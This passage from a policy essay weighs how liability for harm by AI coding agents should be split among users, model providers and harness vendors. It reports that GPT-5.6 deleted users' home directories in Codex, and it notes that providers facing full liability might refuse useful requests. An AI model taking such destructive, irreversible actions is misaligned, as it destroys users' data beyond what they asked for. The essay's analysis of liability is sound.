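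| Product Liability Directive | Possibly, for private data | Possibly, for private data | Doubtful |

### Who should bear the duty

The argument for putting the duty on users and their employers is that they control access. A user decides which folders and keys to expose, and nobody else knows where her documents are. OWASP's rule that programmers are responsible for the code they commit follows from this. The rule is reasonable for a professional with a security team, but much less so for someone who can't read a shell command and uses a product that doesn't expect her to.

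Providers are better placed than users to find and fix faults in the model. When GPT-5.6 deleted home directories in Codex, OpenAI could look for the common cause and change the model for everyone, while each user could learn about the fault only by losing files or reading about someone else's loss. But a provider knows little about each machine, and if it had to pay for every bad outcome, it would have good reason to refuse useful requests, such as help clearing a full disk. It also can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

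Harness vendors control the step where text becomes a command. They decide whether the sandbox starts by default and whether a sandbox failure stops the agent. Only they could deliver the fix for Plugin4Shell. The main objection to binding them by law is that many harnesses are free, and some are just a few dozen lines of code that one person wrote. If the law covers only commercial vendors, users may move to exempt tools with fewer protections.

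Dividing the duty by step seems fairer than giving all of it to one party. Commercial harness vendors would be responsible for unsafe defaults, providers for dangerous errors that their models make repeatedly, and employers for the access they grant. The woman who lost her documents would still need to show which command deleted them and whether she had approved it. A harness could help by keeping a log that the agent can't alter, as the joint guidance recommends.
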